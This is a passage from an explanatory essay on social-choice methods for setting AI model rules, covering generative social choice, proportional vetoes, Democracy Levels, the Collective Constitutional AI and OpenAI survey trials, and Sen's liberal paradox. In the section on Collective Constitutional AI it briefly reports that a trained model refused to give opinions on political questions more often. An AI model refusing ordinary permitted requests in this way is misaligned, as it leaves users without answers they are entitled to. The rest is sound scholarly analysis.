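To choose five statements for 100 people, the process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside and repeats the search among the other 80. If the model performed both tasks perfectly, the result would satisfy what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means that each statement represents an equal number of people, and that no group of 20 would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating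 their assigned statements below it.

Fish and colleagues tested the process in November 2023 as part of an OpenAI grant programme. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and used GPT-4 to turn the answers into five statements. They then asked another 100 people to rate the statements, and assigned 20 raters to each statement to best fit their ratings. Seventy-five raters said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly".

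This is a good result, but the topic was fairly easy, since four of the five statements stress privacy, which suggests that the public was not deeply divided. Of the seven people who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. Seven people are too few to be entitled to one of the five statements, so the process can satisfy its axiom even if no statement represents their views.

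A later version of the paper tested the model's predictions on a more divisive subject, abortion. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind so far with provable guarantees of representation. Those guarantees originally depended on perfect answers from the language model. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculated how much errors weaken them. Suppose 300 staff want five statements, so a group of 60 deserves one. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible statement's support, the guarantee covers only groups of 75 or more. If its predictions of people's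 ratings can also be wrong by one level in either direction, a group may get statements up to two levels worse than one it could have agreed on.

Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length, so that larger groups get more words. They tested this version on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about improving the city. On the Bowling Green comments, its statements averaged 3.54 out of 6 for how well they represented people, against 2.54 to 3.06 for four simpler methods. The new method had the highest average on all four datasets, although on one set of drug reviews its lead over two of the alternatives could be due to chance.

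GPT-4o both wrote and scored these statements, and no person rated them. Boehmer and colleagues used separate instructions for the two tasks to keep the scoring independent, but found that the two resulting sets of predictions agreed only weakly. Since both were meant to estimate the same opinions, at least one must have been fairly inaccurate. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the generated ones. The organisers would adopt the generated set only if no participant's statement revealed an unrepresented group.

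### Rules that contradict each other

A summary of public opinion can include opposing statements, because its purpose is to show where people disagree. But a model has to follow its rules, and it may be unable to follow two opposing rules at once.

Suppose 180 staff want the model to flag every abnormal test result, and 120 want it to flag none so that doctors keep checking the records themselves. Doctors overlook 1% of abnormal results when the model flags them all, and 2% when they check every record themselves. A proportional process adopts both rules, so the trained model flags 60% of abnormal results. If doctors come to rely on the flags, they might still overlook only 1% of the flagged results but 30% of the others, or 12.6% overall. Both groups would then be worse off than if the other group's rule had been adopted alone.

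In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) warn that when people are strongly polarised, proportional methods may force contradictory points into a joint statement. They contrast a buffet, where guests can ignore the dishes they dislike, with a university department's binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. The model's rules are like the guidelines, but the ten blocks of computing time are like the buffet, since a research project that the clinics dislike harms them only by using up a block.

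The consortium can avoid direct contradictions by listing the issues first and choosing exactly one rule for each. Proportionality then applies across issues, so the larger group gets its way on about six in ten. But rules on different issues can still conflict. One group may want the model to send replies to patients without a nurse's approval because it expects the replies to be cautious. If the other group wins the vote on dose questions and the model gives full instructions, unsupervised replies become much more dangerous. Staff who would accept either rule alone may reject the combination, so the consortium should vote on closely related issues as a package.

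### A veto in proportion to size

When people must live with a rule they oppose, avoiding what they cannot tolerate may matter more than including their favourites. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group a number of vetoes in proportion to its size. With n voters and m options, a group T can strike out

v(T) = ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks an option if there is a set B of other options that every member prefers to it, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside B:

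m − |B| ≤ v(T)

The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that there is always at least one.

In the earlier example about a missed dose, 180 raters rank full instructions (A) above instructions with a pharmacist's check (B) above a referral to a doctor (C). The other 120 rank B above C above A. The smaller group has ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 veto and can use it to block A, because all its members prefer both B and C to A. All 300 raters prefer B to C, and together they have two vetoes, which is enough to block C. The 180 who prefer A to B would need two vetoes to force the choice of A, but they have only ⌈1.8⌉ − 1 = 1. B is therefore the only alternative left, even though a majority ranks A first.

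*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses the same 60–40 division to show that the right answer depends on what is being decided. A president whom the majority opposes may be unable to govern. A meeting time that suits only 60% of people leaves the hall half-empty, and a peace settlement that 40% find unacceptable may not end the violence. Safety rules that all three members must follow are more like the peace settlement.

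The core can contain several options, so Ianovski and Kondratev also give a way to choose one. All voters start "eating" their last choice at the same speed and move up to their next-worst choice when it is gone. In the missed-dose example, 180 people eat C while 120 eat A. When C is gone, a third of A remains. The 180 then start on B, but half of B is left when the others finish A, so B wins.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists applications of the veto core to siting wind farms, managing spent nuclear fuel and training models on data held in separate places. It also describes a variant by Kızılkaya and Kempe in which an option is harder to veto the more voters rank it among their top k choices. A larger k protects minorities more and gives majorities less power.

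Even so, a veto in proportion to size can fail to protect a substantial minority. With n voters and m options, an option in the core can be the last choice of up to n/m voters, according to *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023). With 300 staff and three options, that limit is 100 people, so the clinics' entire staff could rank an option last and be unable to block it alone. Adding a fourth option would give the same 100 people a veto.

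Adding options can also take protection away. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of A that every rater ranks just below A. The 120 still have one veto but now need two to block both versions. The 180 now have two vetoes, enough to strike out B and C and ensure that a version of A wins. Since everyone prefers A to its paraphrase, A becomes the only option in the core. The organisers would therefore need to merge near-duplicates before the vote.

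Strengthening groups' veto power can rule out every option. Suppose a group could veto an option whenever each member preferred enough other options to it, even if the members preferred different ones. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example in which two voters rank three options in opposite orders. Each voter vetoes the other's favourite, and together they veto the compromise because each prefers their own favourite to it.

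Aziz and colleagues extend the proportional veto core to sets of rules and prove that a set meeting their standard always exists. One way to find such a set is to elect the rules to leave out. Suppose the consortium must adopt ten of 15 candidate rules. The organisers reverse every ranking and use the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses in its elections, to elect five rules for exclusion. The other ten become the rulebook. If the 120 staff agree on which rules are worst, they can keep out two of them, and the 180 can keep out three if they agree among themselves. Checking whether a rulebook chosen in some other way meets the standard can take impractically long in the worst case, but is manageable when there are few candidate rules.

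If the two groups each rank the other's rule on test results last, they exclude both rules. This prevents the dangerous mixture, but it leaves the engineers to decide what the model should flag. And if the 120 find four rules intolerable, they can be sure of excluding only two, however serious their objections. A veto held by the clinics as an institution would not depend on the number of staff.

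## Public input to AI rules and who has the last word

Suppose the consortium's staff elect ten rules for the model by one of these methods, and the engineers who run the cluster adopt eight and drop two. Even if the election was perfectly proportional, the engineers made the final decision. Input is binding if the operator must carry out the result, whereas in a consultation the operator may consider the result and then reject it.

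### Six levels of control

Several steps lie between consultation and full public control. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes six "Democracy Levels", based on which parts of a decision a "unilateral authority" (whoever could otherwise decide alone) has handed to a democratic process. In the consortium's version below, the engineers are the unilateral authority.

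| Level | Who does what | Rules on replies to patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The authority decides alone | The engineers write the rules |
| 1 | A democratic process informs the authority | Staff make recommendations, and the engineers use what they like |
| 2 | The process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority rejects or amends it in a way fixed beforehand | Staff write the rules, and the engineers may reject one only on grounds listed in advance |
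| 3 | The decision is binding, if it is feasible and answers the question asked | The engineers must apply the staff's rules |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met | Every new version of the model triggers a vote |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | Staff control the timing and the procedure too |

Input becomes binding at level 3, but the engineers still choose whether to ask and what to ask. They could hold a binding staff vote on the greeting in letters to patients and never hold one on drug doses. At level 4 they no longer choose when to ask, and at level 5 they no longer control the procedure.

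An organisation can operate at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has to follow those rulings. The Board's broader policy opinions are at level 1 because they are only advice. The Board was never meant to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI do aim to be representative, but they are also only at level 1. An operator can therefore offer representativeness without power, or the reverse.

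The framework does not recommend the highest level for every decision. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding vote commits the operator to a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for handing over power when a decision affects third parties, they cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. The rules on patients' letters meet all three conditions, especially for rural patients with no other clinic nearby, but the choice of backup software for the cluster probably does not meet them.

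### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran one of the best-documented trials of public input. They asked 1,002 American adults what principles an AI chatbot should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

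Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so most of them never voted on most of the statements.

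The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by looking for people who vote alike, and here it found two. A statement's score is the product, across the groups, of the estimated chance that a member agrees with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2)

To see the effect, suppose the consortium's 300 staff fall into opinion groups of 240 and 60:

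| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | All staff | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Keep answers as short as possible" | 216 agree (90%) | 30 agree (50%) | 82% | 0.45 |
| "Say when you are unsure" | 192 agree (80%) | 54 agree (90%) | 82% | 0.72 |

The two statements have the same overall support, but the first scores much lower because half of the smaller group does not agree with it. The rule gives both groups the same weight whatever their size, so it protects minorities that are distinct enough for the software to find.

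Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. To reach that score, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as training instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

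They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness.

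The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the change in bias is good evidence that public input can alter a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the public got what it asked for, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group than the standard model's. The researchers think this happened because the public model refused to give an opinion more often.

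Participants knew that their votes would shape rules for a chatbot, but the researchers decided how to turn votes into rules and what to do with the resulting model, which remained a research model. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a model that it released. They rate the trial as arguably level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it could reject them, and level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

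### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company compared it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself. They could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English.

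OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

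The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to those of participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up on subtler points, such as the value participants would place on noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not read responses from a million people.

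Staff then reviewed the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a clarification on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow political content tailored to particular audiences or erotica for adults. OpenAI says its reviewers considered risks that the survey could not measure, including political persuasion on a massive scale. It also says participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence on the model. The researchers never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

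In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content after all, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. It is unclear whether the survey influenced this decision, but participants could not require the change in August and had no formal say over its timing or safeguards in October.

OpenAI still had the last word the following spring. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes and that anyone at the company can propose one. Final approval comes from people across OpenAI's functions, such as research, product and policy, which puts the process at level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

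### Recording the reasons behind a preference

A ranking of responses shows which one a person prefers but not why, so OpenAI's researchers had also asked the survey participants to rate possible criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and let them add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results as *CoVal*, a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about universal basic income, for example, one participant might want the model to take a clear side while another wants it to stay neutral. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, chosen mainly for high average ratings. A language model helped merge and rewrite them, and people reviewed the result. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

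They also turned the criteria into scores for new responses and tested the scores on 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They are therefore useful for spotting gaps between a model and public opinion, but are a poor guide to what a particular patient or nurse wants.

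Many of the same people took part in the test, but they were asked to rank new responses, not to approve any rules. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a research tool and stress that its criteria represent participants' views, not OpenAI's. Nothing in it commits the company to training a model on the results.

### Voting with tokens

A university-led experiment by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, reported in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested whether the voting method changes what people choose and how they feel about it. The 114 participants, all American users of generative AI, read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with an AI system and then with one another, and voted on how to improve such interpretations.

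The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. In two groups, everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other two, 20% of participants held 80% of the tokens. One group in each pair used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. The other used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens spent, so four tokens count as two votes and 16 count as four.

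In a group of 30 with the unequal distribution, six people would each have 16 times as many tokens as each of the other 24. If everyone spent all their tokens on one option, the six would control 80% of the votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, each would have only four times as many votes as the others, so together they would control 50%.

The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants gave to each option. Some shares add up to less than 100%.

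| Group | Give more specific facts | Analyse speakers' emotions | Add a way for users to give feedback | Keep the current model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but the four options rank in the same order in every row of the table. The averages count each participant equally, regardless of how many tokens they had, so they show what participants wanted better than which option would have won a close vote. The effect on attitudes is clearer. Participants with quadratic voting or equal tokens worried less that the distribution of power would lead to unexpected results. Yet the group with quadratic voting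 and unequal tokens rated the process highest, averaging 4.17 out of 5. Participants did not know which group they were in, which may explain why the inequality bothered them so little.

Some participants doubted that anyone would carry out their decision. They had reason to, because only OpenAI, not the researchers, could change GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues suggest that government guidelines and later audits could help ensure that developers comply with such votes.

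### Reasons to keep a veto

None of these exercises bound a developer, and developers can offer serious reasons for that. Someone who judges 20 responses one at a time cannot see what happens when millions of people receive similar responses. A developer may also know that the model cannot reliably apply a rule, for instance because it cannot tell an adult from a child. If the rule causes harm, the developer is likely to take the blame.

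Companies may also fear that democratic processes will slow them down or conflict with their duty to shareholders. Ovadya and colleagues reply that better-designed processes need not be slow, and that a company can gain from decisions the public regards as legitimate. They add that maximising profit benefits society only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which generally requires effective government action. These replies make it reasonable for a company to try binding public input, but don't show that doing so would be in every company's interest.

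The arguments for a veto justify a narrower power than most developers keep. If the worry is that staff might adopt a rule that is illegal or that the model cannot follow, the consortium could let the engineers reject rules on those two grounds alone and require them to explain each rejection in writing. That would be level 2. If the engineers could also reject any rule they considered "unwise", the staff would in practice be back at level 1.

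The staff could also make a binding decision that expires. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of one that lasts two years or until a model passes a certain test. This limits the damage from a mistake without letting the operator decide whether the decision was a mistake.

### Choosing the procedure is already a moral choice

Some critics object to combining preferences at all, whether or not the result is binding. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, has argued that society has no single combined view for an AI system to discover. Designers first have to decide whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Each decision raises moral questions and can drastically change how the system behaves. On this view, a developer that claims only to follow the public is hiding the value judgments it made in choosing the procedure.

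Collective Constitutional AI supports much of this criticism. Huang and colleagues chose to survey Americans, leave out people unfamiliar with generative AI, treat some statements as irrelevant and stop at 95 ideas. They could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more influence in training. They acknowledge that such choices affect how well the final principles represent the public.

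Defenders of aggregation can fairly reply that nobody can avoid these choices. Baum himself points out that designers who reject social choice face similar problems, such as whether to count future generations. If Anthropic's staff write the constitution alone, they have also chosen to count the views of only a very small group. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process that produced them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

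People can dispute whether a process is fair in this sense, but they can at least inspect it. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone can apply another voting rule to the same votes and see which principles change. The consortium could compare procedures for its rulebook, as it could for its training labels, and debate only the rules whose adoption depends on the procedure.

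The trials suggest that the choice of rule often matters little when people broadly agree. In the Polis votes, the researchers scored division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median score was 0.25, equivalent to 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing. The full and core versions of CoVal ranked about 90% of response pairs in the same order. Baum's objection is strongest on divisive questions, and the largest gaps in OpenAI's survey were on such questions.

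### Preferences that change and people who change them

Another objection is that stated preferences are too unstable to base rules on. People may not have thought about a question before being surveyed, and their answers can depend on the wording, the order of the questions or the news that week. OpenAI admits that its method does not capture how people's principles change over time or how they would trade one off against another. Even a careful process may change the preferences it measures, as the designers of Pittsburgh's food-donation algorithm noticed.

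Participants can also manipulate the combined result. In the full version of CoVal, the weight of a criterion is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Suppose 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4. Its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. A participant who writes a new criterion is the only person who rates it, so a rating of 10 gives it a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. One person's criterion can therefore outweigh one rated by 16 people. This does little harm in a research dataset, because nobody gains from exaggerating. If the same scores decided how the consortium's model treated patients, every member of staff would have a reason to write their own criteria and rate them all 10.

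Other rules have different weak points. Under group-aware consensus, if 30 of the smaller group's 54 supporters of the statement "Say when you are unsure" vote against it, its score falls from 0.72 to 0.32, even though total support is still 72%. Under quadratic voting, people can get more votes by opening several accounts, because 16 tokens buy four votes from one account but 16 votes from 16 accounts. Organisers can prevent this by checking identities, and the American trials recruited participants instead of opening the vote to everyone online.

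The operator can manipulate the result too, by choosing which prompts to show or which statements come first. The model may also influence the voters. Sharma and colleagues cite research showing that conversations with language models can change people's political views. Nurses who use the consortium's model every day might come to prefer the kind of answer it gives, and a later vote would then partly measure the model's effect on them.

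Defenders of aggregation often recommend deliberation before a vote. Participants hear evidence, question experts and discuss the subject with people who disagree. Ovadya and colleagues favour such processes, usually with participants chosen by lot, and argue that they are especially useful when people's immediate choices differ from what they would want on reflection. Choosing by lot also makes it harder for an organised group to fill the meeting with its supporters. But deliberation gives influence to whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing, so the consortium would need to let members with opposing views approve both.

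The trials provide little evidence on whether deliberation helps. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered results. OpenAI's participants worked alone. Everyone in the token experiment joined discussions before voting, so there was no comparison group that voted without discussion. The researchers noticed that people's conversations with the AI tended to begin positively, whereas group discussions began with concerns and debate. The setting affected what people said, but it is unclear whether it affected their votes.

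The other common answer to changing preferences is for the consortium to vote again when opinions shift. Some parts of this process already exist, since OpenAI regularly revises the Model Spec and has returned to many of the same survey participants. But an operator that decides when to hold each vote can keep holding them until it gets the result it wants and then stop. A fixed schedule prevents this, which is one reason to prefer level 4 to level 3. The consortium could also check whether the model is shaping opinion by comparing the votes of staff who use it every day with those of staff who rarely do.

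### What a survey leaves out

A survey can also record agreement where there is none. Suppose all 300 staff agree that the model should "respect the patient's family". The clinic nurses take this to mean including the daughter who manages her father's medicines, while the hospital staff take it to mean politely keeping relatives away from confidential records. The statement gets a perfect consensus score even though the two groups want the model to do opposite things.

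Critics argue that this problem is especially bad for communities whose values depend on shared practices and history. When researchers reduce those values to a sentence or a number that can be compared with everyone else's, much of the meaning is lost. The community may then have officially agreed to something it would never have accepted.

One prompt in CoVal asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the practice of having several wives, in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion calls for relevant Islamic context to explain why people there practise and accept it, and another calls for the response to avoid moral or religious commentary. The core version calls for a neutral and culturally sensitive tone but drops the Islamic context. This may well be a sensible compromise among 1,000 people from 19 countries, but a reader of the core version would not know that anyone had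 asked for the religious background. The criteria also don't show what people in rural Senegal think, because the researchers did not set out to ask them.

Supporters of surveys can reply that better methods lose less information. Asking about specific cases helps, because the nurses and the hospital staff would soon discover that they disagree if both had to judge a reply to the daughter. For similar reasons, Huang and colleagues recommend showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. They also suggest more time, education and suitable language when a process involves a community with little experience of AI. OpenAI's survey asked about specific responses and collected written reasons, and the full version of CoVal preserves minority views that an average would hide.

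These methods help an operator understand disagreement, but the model must still respond when the daughter writes. If it serves everyone with a single rule, that rule has to favour one of the two meanings of respect over the other. OpenAI raises the possibility of several default behaviours that reflect different perspectives. Someone would then have to decide which default applies to which patient, but the nurses would no longer have to persuade the whole consortium to share their idea of respect.

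### Rules need someone to interpret them

The most far-reaching objection comes from some legal scholars, who argue that democracy cannot consist of preferences that a developer collects once and stores in a model. Written rules always have gaps, and people need courts, legislatures and other recognised bodies to settle what the rules mean in new situations and to change them. Those bodies depend on officials and ordinary citizens who follow their rulings and press others to do the same. On this account, an AI system trained on last year's survey may have democratic values and still undermine democracy, because it has no way to detect that a legitimate body has since ruled differently.

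Suppose the consortium's staff vote that the model must refer every question about drug doses to a pharmacist. A patient then asks whether she can take her vitamin D with breakfast. The 300 votes on the rule do not settle whether it covers her question. If the model reads the rule broadly, the pharmacist may receive hundreds of trivial requests, but if it reads the rule narrowly, another patient may get a casual answer about a medicine that is dangerous on an empty stomach.

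In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted for a principle asking for objective and unbiased responses without seeing how a model would apply it. The model trained on the resulting public constitution explained at length why the moon landings were real, whereas the standard model declined to answer. But it was also more likely than the standard model to refuse to give opinions on political questions. Both behaviors are plausible readings of "objective". Huang and colleagues also left the model to handle conflicts between principles, and they say that these trade-offs will need much more human input.

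The usual response is that aggregation and institutions depend on each other. A panel that interprets the consortium's rules needs a voting rule for when its members disagree. The staff also need a way to choose the panel and to overturn an interpretation that most of them reject. The higher Democracy Levels include arrangements of this kind, and at level 5 several bodies check one another and can change the procedure. Defenders can fairly say that a survey was meant to be only one part of such a system.

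This reply answers the objection in principle, but the trials did not test it. Their participants helped write or evaluate rules but then had no authority over what the rules meant. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law for unforeseen situations, and it publishes examples to guide interpretation. But OpenAI decides which examples to publish, and the model applies them to each new question. For the consortium to do better, the staff who vote for the rule on doses would also have to choose who decides about the vitamin D, and the engineers would have to make sure the model follows that decision the next time someone asks.

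## Members' rights to decide for themselves

The clinics might prefer to settle the question about vitamin D without the votes of the 200 staff at the hospital and the university. They would then be claiming that it falls within their domain of authority. Weighted votes and proportional rules cannot give them this authority, because those methods give a member some influence over every decision. A member with authority makes the final decision on some questions and may have no say on others.

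Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the same complaint about majority voting. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer them white. He then proves that even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

### Authority as a decisive preference

To define a domain of authority formally, write each option as a list:

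a = (a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃)

Here a₀ describes the matters the members share, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ describe the internal affairs of the hospital, the clinics and the university. Two options differ only in the clinics' affairs if they have the same a₀, a₁ and a₃. A member has full authority over its own affairs if it is decisive between any two options that differ only in those affairs, meaning that the group must rank the option the member strictly prefers above the other.

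Suppose two plans differ only in whether the clinics' letters to patients are in large print. If the clinics want large print, the group must rank the large-print plan higher, even if the hospital and the university dislike it.

Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, sketches a similar model in which each person has a separate world that only they can change. If people also care only about their own worlds, nobody has a reason to object to anyone else's choices. Members of a consortium often do care about one another's choices, which gives them reasons to object.

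### Sen's theorem

Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two members each be decisive on at least one pair of options. He proved that no rule can satisfy this condition, universal domain and weak Pareto together if the group's ranking must be free of cycles. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives or require the ranking to be fully transitive.

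Suppose a supplier offers the consortium one licence for an experimental diagnostic module. The licence can go to the hospital (x), to the clinics (y) or to nobody (z). The university leaves the decision to the other two members.

- The hospital ranks z over x over y. It distrusts the module and would rather nobody used it, but if someone must, it wants its own specialists in charge.
- The clinics rank x over y over z. They are eager to see the module in use, and would most like the hospital to have it, hoping that experience will win over the hospital's sceptical doctors.

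The proof then takes three steps:

1. Options x and z differ only in the hospital's affairs, because the clinics have no module either way. The hospital prefers z, so the group must rank z above x.
2. Options y and z differ only in the clinics' affairs. The clinics prefer y, so the group must rank y above z.
3. Both members prefer x to y, so by weak Pareto the group must rank x above y.

The group therefore ranks y above z, z above x, and x above y. Every possible decision breaks one of the conditions:

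| Decision | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| The hospital gets the licence (x) | The hospital has a right to refuse it and wants to |
| The clinics get the licence (y) | Both members would rather the hospital had it |
| Nobody gets the licence (z) | The clinics have a right to it in preference to nobody, and want it |

A cycle can arise even when the two rights have no option in common. Suppose the hospital is decisive between a and b, and the clinics between c and d. If the hospital ranks them d, a, b, c and the clinics rank them b, c, d, a, the hospital's right puts a above b and the clinics' right puts c above d. Both prefer b to c and d to a, so the collective ranking puts a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a.

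Sen's example, as Parikh retells it, is about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier if Prude had to. The hospital's preferences match Prude's, and the clinics' match Lewd's.

The proof uses each right in one direction only. A seminar presentation, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), states the theorem for such one-way rights, provided that the two rights neither favour the same option nor count against the same option. The consortium can use this exception by letting each member refuse the module but not claim it, since both rights then favour z. The hospital can still put z above x, but the clinics can only put z above y, which they do not want. The group can therefore rank z first, x second and y third without a contradiction.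 Rights to refuse cannot create a cycle under other rankings either. If the hospital's refusal put z above x, a cycle would need unanimous preferences that rank x above z, but the hospital prefers z to x.

The drawback is that the clinics go without a module they want, because it now requires someone else's consent. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study a related arrangement, in which a group may rank certain options above others only if everyone agrees. They determine exactly when such requirements are compatible with a suitable version of the Pareto condition. Much as in Sen's theorem, they rarely are, though some natural requirements are compatible.

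### Ruling out the troublesome preferences

Few people have disputed the proof. When the economists Hillinger and Lapham criticised the theorem, Sen noted in a reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that they accepted its validity and rejected only his definition of liberalism. Most later critics have also challenged a premise.

One option is to relax universal domain, the requirement that the rule work for any preferences members might have. If the hospital stopped caring whether the clinics had the module, the cycle would disappear, so a rule could work well in a group whose members don't care about each other's private choices. But the consortium cannot know in advance that its members will be like this, and a right gives them little protection if it works only when nobody objects to its use.

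This difficulty is especially serious for republicans in the philosophical sense. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and leads to a version of the same paradox. It adds that republicans cannot easily escape the paradox by restricting the domain. The clinics would not be free in Pettit's sense if their authority depended on the hospital happening to have no opinion about them.

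### Rights that lapse when they backfire

In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed that a member's right should lapse when using it would not benefit the member. Suppose a member has a right to put *a* above *b*. The right lapses if other members' rights, or unanimous preferences, would then replace *a* with a third option that the member likes no better than *b*.

The hospital has a right to put z above x. But if it uses that right, the clinics' right puts y above z, and the hospital likes y even less than x. The hospital's right therefore lapses. The clinics' right to put y above z survives, because z is already their last choice and nothing that replaced y could be worse for them than z. The group ranks x above y by unanimity and y above z by the clinics' right, so the hospital gets the licence. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these rights alienable and reports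 that they are consistent with universal domain and the Pareto principle.

Oddly, the hospital ends up with a module it distrusts, only to keep the clinics from getting it, and it never agreed to this. Under the rule, the hospital loses its right because its ranking implies that it would be better off giving that right up. But people sometimes have reasons to insist on a right even when doing so leaves them worse off. For example, a doctor who refuses to use an untested tool does not usually change her mind because a colleague will use it if she doesn't.

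The members could make the waiver voluntary by signing a contract in which the hospital takes the licence and the clinics withdraw. But once the hospital has the licence, it would rather leave the module switched off. The clinics could enforce the contract only by monitoring how the hospital diagnoses its patients, which is the kind of interference the hospital's right was supposed to prevent.

### Limits on unanimity

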